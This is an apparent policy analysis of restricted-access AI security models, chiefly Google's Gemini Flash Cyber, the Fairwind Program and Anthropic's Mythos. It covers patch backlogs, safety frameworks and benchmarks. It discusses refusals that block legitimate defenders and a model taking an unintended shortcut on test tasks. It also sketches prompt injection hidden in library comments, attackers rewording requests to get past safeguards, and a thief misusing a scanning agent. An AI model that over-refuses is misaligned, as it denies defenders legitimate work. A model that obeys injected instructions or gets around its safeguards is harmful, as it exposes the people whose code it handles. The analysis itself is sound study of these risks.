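The first number also depends on whether defenders and attackers find the same flaws. Repeated passes with one model tend to find the same ones, which limits a defender's coverage. This overlap helps defenders if attackers later get a similar model, because the defenders will already have found most of the flaws it can find. A very different model might find others.

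Suppose the photo shop reads its customers' pictures with a free open-source library, and the code that fails to check the caption length is in that library. A large company with early access scans the library and reports the flaw, and the volunteers who maintain it publish a patch. The shop remains vulnerable until somebody updates its copy, and anyone can now compare the library's old and new code to see what the volunteers fixed. For a shop that updates once a year, the early discovery may increase the danger for a while. Anthropic acknowledges that models like Mythos make the delay between finding a flaw and installing the patch more dangerous.

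### Whether patches arrive in time

Big companies used the time to patch their software. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, and one release from Palo Alto Networks had over five times as many patches as usual. Epoch AI had tracked a rise in serious published vulnerabilities in April and May. The rise continued in June, when the count reached more than 3.5 times the record from before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in early November that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month.

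Open-source projects as a whole did much worse. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in them, and Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, archived the May figures.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic stopped reporting new flaws. Anthropic also had almost 38,000 candidate flaws in total, most of which nobody had reviewed. It warns that the patches on this list may not be widely installed.

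The backlog is probably less alarming than it looks. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, so some will be false alarms, and it may have missed patches that maintainers released quietly. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity, who works for the vulnerability data company VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's summary counted 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger listed 202 as fixed. The exact patching rate is therefore uncertain, but no plausible correction would raise it from three a day to 21.

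Google Cloud estimates that each patch takes 20 to 70 days, which would be well within a six-month lead. A head start can therefore work for a company that repairs its own code and controls its own updates, as Google does with Chrome and its cloud services, but it works badly for a library that volunteers maintain and thousands of other products copy.

### Those left outside

In June, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. It had admitted about 200 organisations, which is one in 500 even if the total was only 100,000.

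Anthropic's early partners also faced limits on what they could tell others. Quartz (2026) reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive in May that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. Critics argued that the limits disadvantaged smaller organisations. By then, Anthropic had loosened the rules to let partners share key findings outside the programme.

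Small organisations still benefit indirectly. If Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer, so the photo shop doesn't need its own copy of Mythos to protect the software it gets from others. But no large partner has any reason to scan the code the shop wrote itself. For that code, the shop would have to rely on public tools, such as CodeMender with an ordinary Gemini model.

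Many volunteer maintainers already get more reports than they can handle, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Giving them a restricted model only to find more flaws would make things worse, but one that wrote good patches could help a lot. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund, paid in credits for its models, for groups that help projects patch flaws and automate the work. OpenAI offered selected maintainers conditional access to its security agent. Google's charity, Google.org, has put $36 million into 35 cyber clinics that give free help to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and utilities. A hospital with no security staff may well benefit more from having someone to install updates than from early access to any model.

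These efforts only partly address the objection. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) announced free scans for open-source projects and conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### How long the lead lasts

In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as strong as its Mythos model within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

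OpenAI was close much sooner, as GPT-5.5's results in the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks showed in May. By the autumn, open-weight models weren't far behind on Vals AI's CyberBench, though that benchmark doesn't test whole attacks.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier doubts that there was much of a lead to begin with. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) rejects the common belief that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, and complains that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its results. He may be right about finding vulnerabilities, but Epoch AI's index suggests that Mythos Preview had a real lead in writing exploits.

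Supporters of restricted access can reply that a short lead is a reason to hurry, and that even three months helps a company that can patch its software in one. That reply is fair for Mythos but weaker for Flash Cyber. When Google announced Flash Cyber, Anthropic's public Opus 4.8 probably already scored about as well on CyberGym as a single call to Google's model. Attackers who could get around a public model's safeguards would have had a model nearly as good for this kind of work. Google's restriction mainly withheld a cheap model with security training and, perhaps, fewer refusals.

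### Attackers who don't need it

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combine freely available hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API reseller sells on access to a company's model, so some of these attackers may be using models whose makers would have refused them access.

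Restricting access to Flash Cyber could not have stopped attacks that run on open models. The NCSC also said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses. They were breaking in through known flaws and poor security, which they could do faster and more cheaply than before.

The NCSC's report can't show that restriction succeeded. If attackers were still relying on old weaknesses in November, supporters of restriction could argue that the strongest models for finding new ones may not have reached them. But attackers also have little reason to look for new flaws while the old ones work. The report does strengthen the case for spending on patches and basic security. CyberScoop describes a joint report by the security organisations Cloud Security Alliance, SANS and OWASP, which concluded that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to outpace patching.

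### Who gets to choose

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations lobbied Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. A security company with early access can find flaws and build products that its competitors can't. Axios adds that selective access suits the AI companies commercially, since they can limit the danger and still sell the model.

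Google sells security products through Wiz and Google Cloud, so a rival security company that wanted Flash Cyber would have had to ask a competitor to classify it as trusted, under criteria that Google hadn't published. There is no evidence that Google turned a rival away, but an outsider would have had no way to tell.

If access is limited, someone has to choose who gets it, and the developer knows the model best. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from government and industry, might eventually be the best place for this work. Publishing the criteria and opening the application process would be a smaller step, and OpenAI had done much of this before Google announced its pilot.

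Letting governments decide who gets access also has problems. After Anthropic launched Mythos 5, the US government used export controls to suspend all access to it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that the company later restored the model for a set of US organisations, with the government's approval. A hospital or power company that relied on Mythos 5 for its security work could have lost access suddenly, however responsibly it had used the model.

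## Safeguards against misuse

Google could guard Flash Cyber against misuse by restricting who can use it, restricting what CodeMender lets those users do, and restricting the model itself by training it to refuse some requests, filtering its answers or monitoring its users. Google has announced the access restrictions only in outline, documented CodeMender's restrictions fairly well, and published almost nothing about safeguards in the model itself.

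### Limits on who gets in

Popa and Flynn present the restricted pilot as their answer to the dual-use problem. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* notes that Google did not publish its selection criteria. Google also published no rules for participants, such as which employees could use the model or what would happen to an organisation that misused it, though it may have set such rules in private contracts. It did publish rules for the model's successor in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, including background checks on organisations and a ban on sharing access.

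Google also controlled access to the model by offering it only through CodeMender. CodeMender's reasoning runs in Google's data centres, so participants wouldn't receive the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. With the weights, they could copy the model and train away its safeguards. Because participants use the model through an account, Google can revoke their access.

### Limits in the product

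CodeMender can run exploits in a sandbox, and a developer has to approve each patch. These limits mainly protect customers from the agent's mistakes: the sandbox stops a test exploit from damaging the customer's computer, and the approval step keeps bad patches out of the customer's code. They would not hinder a thief, who would want the exploit rather than the patch.

Suppose a thief got into the pilot and knew that the shop reads its pictures with an open-source library. The thief could copy the library's code and have CodeMender scan it. If the agent found a flaw, it could prove it by building a picture file that takes over a test machine, and the thief could then upload that file to the shop. Google Cloud tells customers to clone or copy the code they want to scan, and its overview mentions no check that they own or maintain it. Such a check would be awkward because honest companies have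 good reasons to scan open-source code they didn't write.

CodeMender makes some kinds of misuse harder. It works on source code, so it is a poor tool for attacking a website whose code the attacker can't get. Customers can give the agent context at every stage, but this gives them less control over the model than sending it any request they like.

### Limits in the model

Popa and Flynn don't describe any refusals, filters or monitoring for Flash Cyber. They say they ran their harder tests "without safety guardrails", which suggests that the model normally had some, but they don't say what these were or whether participants would get the model with them switched on. Google released the successor with what it called "a more permissive set of mitigations for cybersecurity", so Flash Cyber may also have had lighter safeguards rather than none.

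The privacy that CodeMender's customers want makes misuse harder to monitor. Google Cloud promises business customers that no Google engineer can read their data in the live service, and that its operators can't see customers' code or sessions even when fixing a fault. A bank with secret code would want these protections, but they make it harder for Google's staff to investigate a suspicious scan. Software could still flag such scans automatically, but Google hasn't said whether it does this, or whether the pilot had the same privacy terms.

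Google has since published more about preventing misuse of a larger model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has chapters on monitoring after launch, action against accounts, and safeguards that act while the model is answering.

### How Google classes cyber risk

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out Google's policy for severe risks. It defines critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The current version, 3.1, published on 17 April, added tracked capability levels for harm that would be significant but not severe.

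Google has no tracked level for cyberattacks. It introduced tracked levels only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for risks from models that do AI research or evade human control. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, praises tracked levels because they make Google act before a risk becomes severe. For cyberattacks, Google has only an alert threshold, set slightly below the critical level. When a model crosses it, Google studies the model more closely and prepares a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. If Google decides the model is still far from the critical level, it may instead move the alert threshold.

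The single critical level for cyber is called Cyber uplift level 1. A model reaches it by giving attackers so much help with high-impact attacks that Google expects additional harm on a severe scale. Google can still release such a model, but it has to do more first:

1. It develops safeguards and tests how well they hold up.
2. It writes a safety case, an argument that others can assess for why the remaining risk is acceptable.
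3. An internal governance body has to accept that argument before anyone outside Google gets the model.
4. Google protects the weights at what it calls Security Level 2+, or decides that other protection is adequate.

Security Level 2+ is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google acknowledges that states might want to steal a model this good at hacking, but argues that more expensive security isn't justified because defenders could respond with automated tools. That argument depends on defenders patching quickly, and the backlog in open-source projects is a reason to doubt that they will.

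Google also treats a small, private release as less risky than a public one, and considers whether other companies' public models are equally capable but have weaker safeguards. This is a fair way to measure the harm that one more model adds. But if every developer reasons this way, each can justify its release by pointing to the others, and all of them are held only to the standard of the least careful company.

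The rules on safeguards against misuse apply only to releases outside Google, so Google didn't need a safety case to run Flash Cyber on Chrome's code, whatever capability level the model had reached.

### How Google tests for the critical level

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of the test. Google's researchers studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. With subject-matter experts, they estimated how much each stage had cost the attackers and how much AI could reduce that cost.

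Google then tested Gemini 3 Pro on 12 hard tasks that each covered one difficult part of an attack, such as writing an exploit for a known vulnerability. The model had between 10 and 200 attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. It solved 11, which put it over the alert threshold, while the Gemini 2.5 models solved 6. Gemini 3 Pro used an unintended shortcut on two of the 11, but Google's experts counted both because they thought it could probably have solved them properly.

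A newer set of 13 tasks simulated whole attacks, in which the model had to break in, explore the network and then break into another system. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google concluded that the model was below the critical level. A model can therefore be very good at the separate skills but remain below that level because it can't combine them.

### The model cards

A model card is a short public document about a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. According to their model cards, the base model and a related model from July are both below the critical level for cyber.

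| Model | Date | Cyber finding | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Over the alert threshold, below the critical level | 11 of 12 hard tasks, 0 of 13 whole attacks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Over the alert threshold, below the critical level | Additional cyber testing, no scores in the card |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Below the critical level | Additional cyber testing, no scores in the card |
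| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Below the critical level | Additional cyber testing, no scores in the card |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | July 2026 | None published | None published |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Over the alert threshold, below the critical level | Full assessment under version 3.1 |

For most severe risks, Google didn't fully assess 3.5 Flash or 3.6 Flash. It relied on the results in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), reasoning that the Flash models had no important new abilities in those areas. But it ran additional cyber tests on 3.5 Flash because earlier Gemini 3 models had crossed the alert threshold for cyber risk. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) reports that it did the same for 3.6 Flash. Neither Flash model's card shows how close the model came to the critical level.

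### No public assessment of Flash Cyber

Google does not appear to have published a model card or a framework assessment for Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. The joint launch post links to cards for 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite but not for Flash Cyber. In late July, Google DeepMind listed a full safety report for only one model, Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's September card for Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't cover that model's Cyber version either.

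Fortune (2025) reported that Google had also released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, and that critics saw this as a breach of promises Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. The omission is easier to excuse for Flash Cyber, because the public couldn't use it. But a leak or a dishonest participant would mostly put people outside the pilot at risk, and they had no model card to read.

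Google may have tested the model without publishing the results. Its framework also allows it to skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if the governance body accepts the risk. A small pilot could qualify, but Google planned to expand the pilot, which would make the exemption harder to defend.

The model card for 3.5 Flash may not be enough to judge the risks of Flash Cyber. Under the framework, a modified model needs a new assessment if it is materially more capable and if that could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk. Popa and Flynn report significant improvements over 3.5 Flash at finding vulnerabilities, so Flash Cyber appears to meet the first condition. Whether it meets the second is a matter of judgement, but there is good reason for caution. Google trained the model further in the one area where its predecessors had already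 triggered an alert, and put it in a harness that can call it several times. The new training may also have made it less likely to refuse requests.

Some indirect evidence suggests that Flash Cyber stayed below the critical level. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored higher than Flash Cyber on Google's private test in 20 programming languages. Google then gave 3.7 Flash a full assessment, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) places it below the critical level, so Flash Cyber is probably below it too. However, the critical level depends on attacks, and Flash Cyber could be better at exploiting flaws even if it is worse at finding them.

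### What refusals cost

The thief and the photo shop's engineer would ask a model for the same picture file, so a refusal stops them both. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), an industry group's report, adds that an advanced ability today may become ordinary defensive practice, so a refusal that is sensible now can later become an obstacle.

Suppose a public model gets 10,000 requests for exploits, 100 from attackers and the rest from defenders. A good filter might block 90% of the attackers' requests and 10% of the defenders'. It would then block 90 requests from attackers and 990 from defenders, or 11 legitimate requests for every malicious one. A stricter filter would block more requests from both groups.

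Attackers can also reword a request and try again. If each version has a 2% chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 87%. It is lower if the attempts tend to fail together. Refusals work much better with monitoring, because someone who has asked for the same exploit 50 times is easy to spot.

In July, Google made two models from 3.5 Flash and took opposite approaches to their safeguards. It strengthened the public 3.6 Flash's safeguards against cyberattacks and made the model harder to jailbreak, or trick into doing something it should refuse. Google DeepMind also trained it to refuse as few beneficial requests as possible. On Google's automated test of borderline requests, unjustified refusals rose by only 0.25 percentage points compared with 3.5 Flash. But that test doesn't measure security work separately, and 3.6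 Flash's weak score on Vals AI's benchmark suggests that the changes hindered defenders more than the average user.

According to Google Cloud's November documentation, the safeguards on Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon may block requests to write an exploit or verify a vulnerability. When that happens, CodeMender now automatically retries with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber if the customer has access to it, and otherwise with the public 3.8 Flash. Google Cloud also advises customers with access to use a cyber model for verification, which separates real flaws from false alarms. If safeguards block this step, the developer is left with a long list of possible flaws without knowing which are real.

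Because Flash Cyber accepts these requests, Google needs other safeguards. It has to check who the users are, limit what they can do with the model, and detect misuse. Google has announced user checks and published some of the limits, but it has not explained how it would detect misuse.

### A defensive model that writes exploits

In the two-hour session on Google's cloud services, Flash Cyber wrote an exploit that worked every time. It would also have worked for a criminal until Google fixed the flaw. "Defensive" therefore describes the users and work Google intended the model for.

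One exploit doesn't put the model at Google's critical level, which concerns severe harm from high-impact attacks. But a hard task in Google's test could involve only exploiting a known vulnerability, whereas Flash Cyber also found the flaw it exploited. That would have been a good reason for Google to run the full set of simulated attacks on the model and publish the score.

According to Security Affairs' *Google Released Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber AI*, a DeepMind spokesperson confirmed that Google also planned to add features for red-teaming, in which security staff attack their own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. This work is useful and many companies pay for it, but it requires the skills to carry out a whole attack. Gemini 3 Pro stayed below the critical level because it fell short on those skills.

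## Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and the Fairwind Program

Google replaced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber after 43 days. On 2 September 2026 it released Gemini 3.8 Flash to the public and gave approved defenders a security version, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, through a new access scheme called the Fairwind Program.

The two new models share a core. In July, Google had fine-tuned a finished general model for security. In September, it attributed some of the shared core's gains in coding and reasoning to security training, so the model that anyone can buy also received part of that training.

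### Not only for governments

Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber is not limited to governments, despite the headline of *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments* (Constantin, 2026). The article itself also mentions trusted testers, and many kinds of company are eligible, according to Google's own pages.

According to Flynn, Google is first admitting governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure (healthcare, telecommunications, energy and finance), and technology platforms that a great deal of other software depends on. Google's launch post adds software maintainers. Zeeb names the companies Armadin, Palo Alto Networks, Snowflake and Wiz as members.

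Flynn put the total at more than 650 partners on launch day, over three times as many organisations as Anthropic had admitted to Project Glasswing by June. But some Fairwind partners may not have the model. Google DeepMind says only "a set of" them have access to its cyber models, and Google hasn't published how many.

### What members agree to

Google published almost no rules for the July pilot. By late November, Google DeepMind's Fairwind page set out quite a few.

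| | Pilot announced in July | Fairwind Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Governments and "trusted partners", with no definition | Governments, infrastructure operators, technology platforms, software maintainers and security companies |
| How to apply | No public route | Through a Google Cloud account team |
| Checks on applicants | None published | Background checks on security history and ethical record |
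| Staff who may use the model | None specified | Internal security, incident-response and penetration-testing teams |
| Login | No published rule | A separate login for each user, with phishing-resistant authentication |
| Records | No published rule | Members must track employees' access and use |
| Passing on access | No published rule | No sharing, redistribution or resale |
| Purpose | Finding and fixing flaws | Defence and academic research |

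Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The login rule protects against a common trick in which a criminal uses a fake login page to collect an employee's password and the login code from their phone. A phishing-resistant method, such as a hardware security key, works only on the real site, so the criminal gets nothing useful.

Rules like these matter more as membership grows. Suppose each member has a 0.1% chance of account misuse per year. The chance of at least one case in a year is then about 5% with 50 members and about 48% with 650.

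Fairwind also lets members do more than scan code. They may simulate attacks, analyse malware and reverse-engineer programs (work out how they operate without the source code). Members also seem to have more direct access to the model. In July, Google planned to offer it only through CodeMender, but Google DeepMind now says partners "can" use CodeMender with the model instead of building their own harness. Direct access gives members more control over the model, so Google relies more on having chosen them well.

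Enforcement is the program's weak point. Members keep the records of their own employees' use, which helps guard against misuse by a rogue employee but not by a dishonest member. Google hasn't said whether it inspects those records or what it does when a member breaks the rules.

The conditions also suit companies better than volunteers. Software maintainers are on Google's list, but a member may give access only to its internal security staff, and a library maintained by three people in their evenings has no such staff. Unless Google makes exceptions, the programme will do little for the open-source projects with the longest backlogs of unpatched flaws. The photo shop would probably not qualify either, though any Google Cloud customer can run CodeMender with a public model.

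### Finding more flaws

Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 86.2% on CyberGym, the benchmark of known flaws in C and C++ projects. It beat GPT-5.5-Cyber by 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. Its 2.4-point lead over Mythos 5 is harder to attribute to chance, since two equally good models would differ by that much only about 6% of the time. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6%, almost the same as Mythos 5.

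The improvement over Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which scored 77.5% in the same chart, is far too large to be due to chance. Both figures probably come from a single call per task. If so, one call to the new model beats the 83.2% that CodeMender reached in July with up to five calls to the old one. Google argued in July that many cheap calls could match a better model, but here a better model at a similar price raised the score more than the extra calls did.

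Wiz tested the model on its own penetration-testing benchmark and reported its recall, the share of the real flaws that a model finds. If the photo shop's code contains 40 flaws and a model sends in 50 reports, 30 of them correct, its recall is 30 out of 40, or 75%, and the 20 false alarms don't affect it.

According to Google, Wiz found "+7.5-9.7% higher recall" than with other leading models, at a cost 2.3 to 5.2 times lower, or 19% to 43% of the rivals' cost. Zeeb takes the recall figure to mean percentage points. If a rival's recall were 60%, the Google model's would be 67.5% to 69.7% on that reading, or 64.5% to 65.8% if Google meant a relative increase. Either way, the gain is modest and the saving matters more. The cost of a whole test is also more useful to know than the price per token that Google advertised in July. But Google owns Wiz, doesn't name the rival models, and gives no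 false-alarm rate.

Google says 3.8 Flash Cyber helped its cloud researchers find the critical flaw in under two hours, saving them months of work. Plumb (2026), in *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents*, also credits the model with finding a flaw that had been in Chrome for 13 years. The Chrome team's agent had found a flaw of about that age early in the year. If this is the same flaw, the new model didn't discover it, though it may have found it again.

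### The turn towards patching

Google writes that it "prioritized" fixing vulnerabilities over "offensive capabilities like exploitation". Its own engineers had good reason to want this because AI had sharply increased the number of reported flaws. Plumb quotes Doug Turner, an engineering director for Chrome, who described this as a "vulnerability apocalypse". Google's September post includes two patching results, its first for a Flash Cyber model.

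The more informative one comes from CWE-Bench, which the company Collinear AI runs. Collinear AI (2026) built 100 repair tasks covering 54 types of software weakness from the CWE catalogue, a standard list of such types. The tasks use well-known open-source projects, which the models have probably seen in training, but Collinear designed them so that remembering the published fix isn't enough.

In one task, the agent had to fix how a program cancels tokens, the digital passes that keep users logged in. Collinear had added a new route through the code with the same weakness as the publicly documented ones. Three of four leading agents fixed the documented routes but missed the new one, and got no credit. This scoring is harsh but sensible, because an attacker could still use the route they missed.

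Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber passed 47.2% of the tasks, practically level with an unnamed leading model at 47.8%. That model was probably Anthropic's Fable 5, which Collinear put at the top of its leaderboard with 47%. A single run of 100 tasks can't produce 47.2%, so the scores are presumably averages over several runs. With five runs, for example, they would mean 236 and 239 successes out of 500.

Zeeb reads Google's chart as showing that the rival costs about three times as much per attempt as 3.8 Flash Cyber. Because their success rates are nearly equal, each correct patch from the rival would also cost about three times as much. This is the best evidence so far for Google's claim that a small security model can save money, and some of it comes from outside Google. Collinear's announcement lists 3.8 Flash Cyber among the models that no other tested model beat on both score and cost.

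Even so, both models failed more than half the tasks, and 18 of the 100 defeated every model that Collinear tried.

In Google's other result, the Chrome security team found that 3.8 Flash Cyber produced 2.6 times as many correct patches for Chrome as the best commercial models, which were much larger. This result is harder to interpret because Google doesn't give the totals, which could be 13 patches against 5 or 260 against 100. Google also doesn't name the other models or explain who decided that a patch was correct.

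The new model only ties with a leading rival on CWE-Bench, but it easily beat the best rivals on Chrome. Google trained the earlier Flash Cyber on tasks from Chromium, so the new model may know that code unusually well. The commercial models may also have refused some tasks, especially if the engineers gave them a working exploit to fix. If either explanation is right, the result is useful to Chrome's engineers but a poor guide to how the model would do on other code, such as a hospital's.

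Such a score can depend heavily on what counts as a correct patch. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that counting every patch that stops the known crash as correct inflates success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average. At that rate, a reported 55% would really be 30%. In the photo shop, a patch that rejects captions of exactly 500 characters would stop the thief's file but still let through a caption of 499 characters. *PatchBench* also found that agents often reproduced the developers' original patch from memory, which won't help with a flaw nobody has fixed. CodeMender's extra checks should catch some bad patches, but Google hasn't said whether the Chrome comparison used them.

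The new emphasis on patching should make the model less dangerous than one trained mainly to attack, since attackers have little use for a model that only writes patches. But patching and exploitation skills tend to improve together, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. Google gave no exploitation score for 3.8 Flash Cyber, so outsiders can't check how much weaker it is at exploitation.

### A public model overtakes the restricted one

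Google also ran a private test of how well vulnerabilities could be found in 20 programming languages. Android Authority's *Gemini 3.8 Flash is out with a new focus on cybersecurity* (2026) and Zeeb report the same three scores from Google's chart.

| Model | Announced | Who could use it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 21 July | Governments and trusted partners | 46.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | The public | 58.9% |
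| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | 2 September | Fairwind members | 71.0% |

A general model therefore outscored the restricted one 23 days after Google announced it. Google hasn't published the number of tasks. With only 100, the probability that the 12.3-point gap is luck would be about 8%. With 300, it would be well under 1%. Google had an interest in a low score for the old Cyber model, since that makes the new one look better, but no interest in showing that a public model had beaten the old one.

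The most likely cause is better general coding skill. Google DeepMind reports that 3.7 Flash scored 65.3% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, up from 49% for 3.6 Flash. Security training seemed to help more than one round of general improvement did in July, but apparently not more than two rounds. The choice of languages may also have helped 3.7 Flash, if Flash Cyber's training emphasized the C and C++ code in projects like Chromium. Google left 3.7 Flash out of its CyberGym chart, so the older Cyber model may still lead in those languages.

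Pilot members therefore had a better model than the public for only a very short time. McCann still described the pilot as upcoming on 27 July, so members could have had the model for at most 17 days before 3.7 Flash came out. That is shorter than Google Cloud's lowest estimate of the time needed to finish a single patch.

However, the public model came with safeguards, and Google had updated those against cyberattacks. If 3.7 Flash refuses more than 21% of the tasks it could otherwise solve, its score falls below the older model's 46.6%. It scored only around 45% on Vals AI's CyberBench, probably because of refusals, so a security team might well have been better off with the weaker model, which would carry out their requests. Attackers who got around the refusals would have had the stronger model.

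A restriction on a named model therefore goes out of date quickly. In July, Google restricted Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber to keep its level of ability from the public. By mid-August, the restriction mainly withheld a model that refuses fewer requests, rather than a more capable one. A rule based on ability would have to cover every model that reaches a certain level, whatever its name. Google's Frontier Safety Framework works this way, but its threshold for severe harm is far above the level at issue here. Google could instead offer the same model with looser safeguards for people who have passed a check, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

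A separate name for the restricted model is useful because a company can easily put it in a contract and check who is using the model, and a hospital's security team can see which product to apply for. But these advantages are no reason to think the restricted model is the most capable one.

### Looser safeguards and a missing assessment

The "more permissive" safeguards on 3.8 Flash Cyber should let a Fairwind member get an exploit for the photo shop's flaw, where 3.8 Flash might refuse to write one. Plumb reports that the Cyber version still has safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google hasn't published a list of what it will and won't do.

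The public models have meanwhile become slightly more cautious. On Google's test of borderline requests, unjustified refusals rose by 0.84 percentage points from 3.6 to 3.7 Flash and by another 1.1 points from 3.7 to 3.8. The test covers all subjects and Google DeepMind keeps changing it, so the figures are only a rough sign of what security staff experience.

A security agent also needs protection from the code it reads. In an attack called prompt injection, somebody could hide instructions in a comment in an open-source library, telling any AI agent to skip a file or run a command on the customer's machine. According to Zeeb, Google cites tests by the security company Gray Swan in which such attacks succeeded 6.0% of the time against 3.8 Flash Cyber and 9.2% against 3.7 Flash. Even the lower rate is high for an agent that may scan thousands of files written by strangers.

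Google's safety assessments do not fully cover the Cyber model. For 3.8 Flash, Google DeepMind relied on its full assessment of 3.7 Flash, which had placed that model below the critical level for cyberattacks. It reasoned that the new model had no "material increases in performance" in the areas the framework covers.

That is hard to reconcile with the launch post, in which Google credits security training with improving the core of both 3.8 models. It may still be right for the public version, since getting better at coding doesn't necessarily make a model better at carrying out a whole attack. The argument is much weaker for 3.8 Flash Cyber, which beat 3.7 Flash by 12.1 points at finding vulnerabilities, has looser safeguards, and isn't mentioned in the assessment of 3.8 Flash. Google may have assessed it privately, but Fairwind's 650 partners and everyone they might put at risk have no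 published result to consult.

### Gemini 4 and the programme in December

Google changed the order of release for its next model, Argon, giving it first to trusted defenders in the Fairwind Program (Kovacs, 2026, *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*). Google said the model had already found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide.

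By the end of November, paying subscribers to Google's AI plans could also use Argon, with safeguards. Defenders' early access was closer to a real head start than the July pilot, because they got Google's strongest model rather than a separate small one. But it lasted two months at most, and some patches take longer than that.

Google DeepMind has published security scores for Argon and for Carbon, the Gemini 4 model that followed it.

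| Benchmark | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-bench (patching) | 71.0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| ExploitGym (exploitation) | 54.8% | 42.0% | 42.4% | 34.5% |
| SEC-bench Pro (security tasks) | 88.2% | 83.4% | 85.4% | No score given |

Another model, Gemini 4 Neon, scored 70.7% on CWE-Bench and 90.5% on SEC-bench Pro. It also scored 51.3% on WebExploitBench, where Opus 5.5 scored 37.1%.

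In September no agent had repaired half of the CWE-Bench tasks, but three months later several general models repaired about two-thirds. Some of that change may be due to new versions of the benchmark that Collinear released in between. If the versions are at all similar, Google's general models and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 57.6%, have overtaken 3.8 Flash Cyber at patching. 3.7 Flash had similarly overtaken that model's predecessor at finding flaws.

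Google said in September that it had prioritized fixing vulnerabilities, but it now advertises exploitation scores as well. Carbon's lead is much larger on ExploitGym than on patching. Google probably ran these tests with safeguards loosened or off, since the safeguards on the public versions may block requests for exploits. If so, subscribers would get weaker performance than the table shows, though a Fairwind member with a cyber version might get the full performance.

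CodeMender now supports two cyber models, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and the security version of Argon. Flash Cyber, the smaller of the two, costs the same as ordinary 3.8 Flash will cost the public after the ordinary model's introductory discount ends on 31 December.
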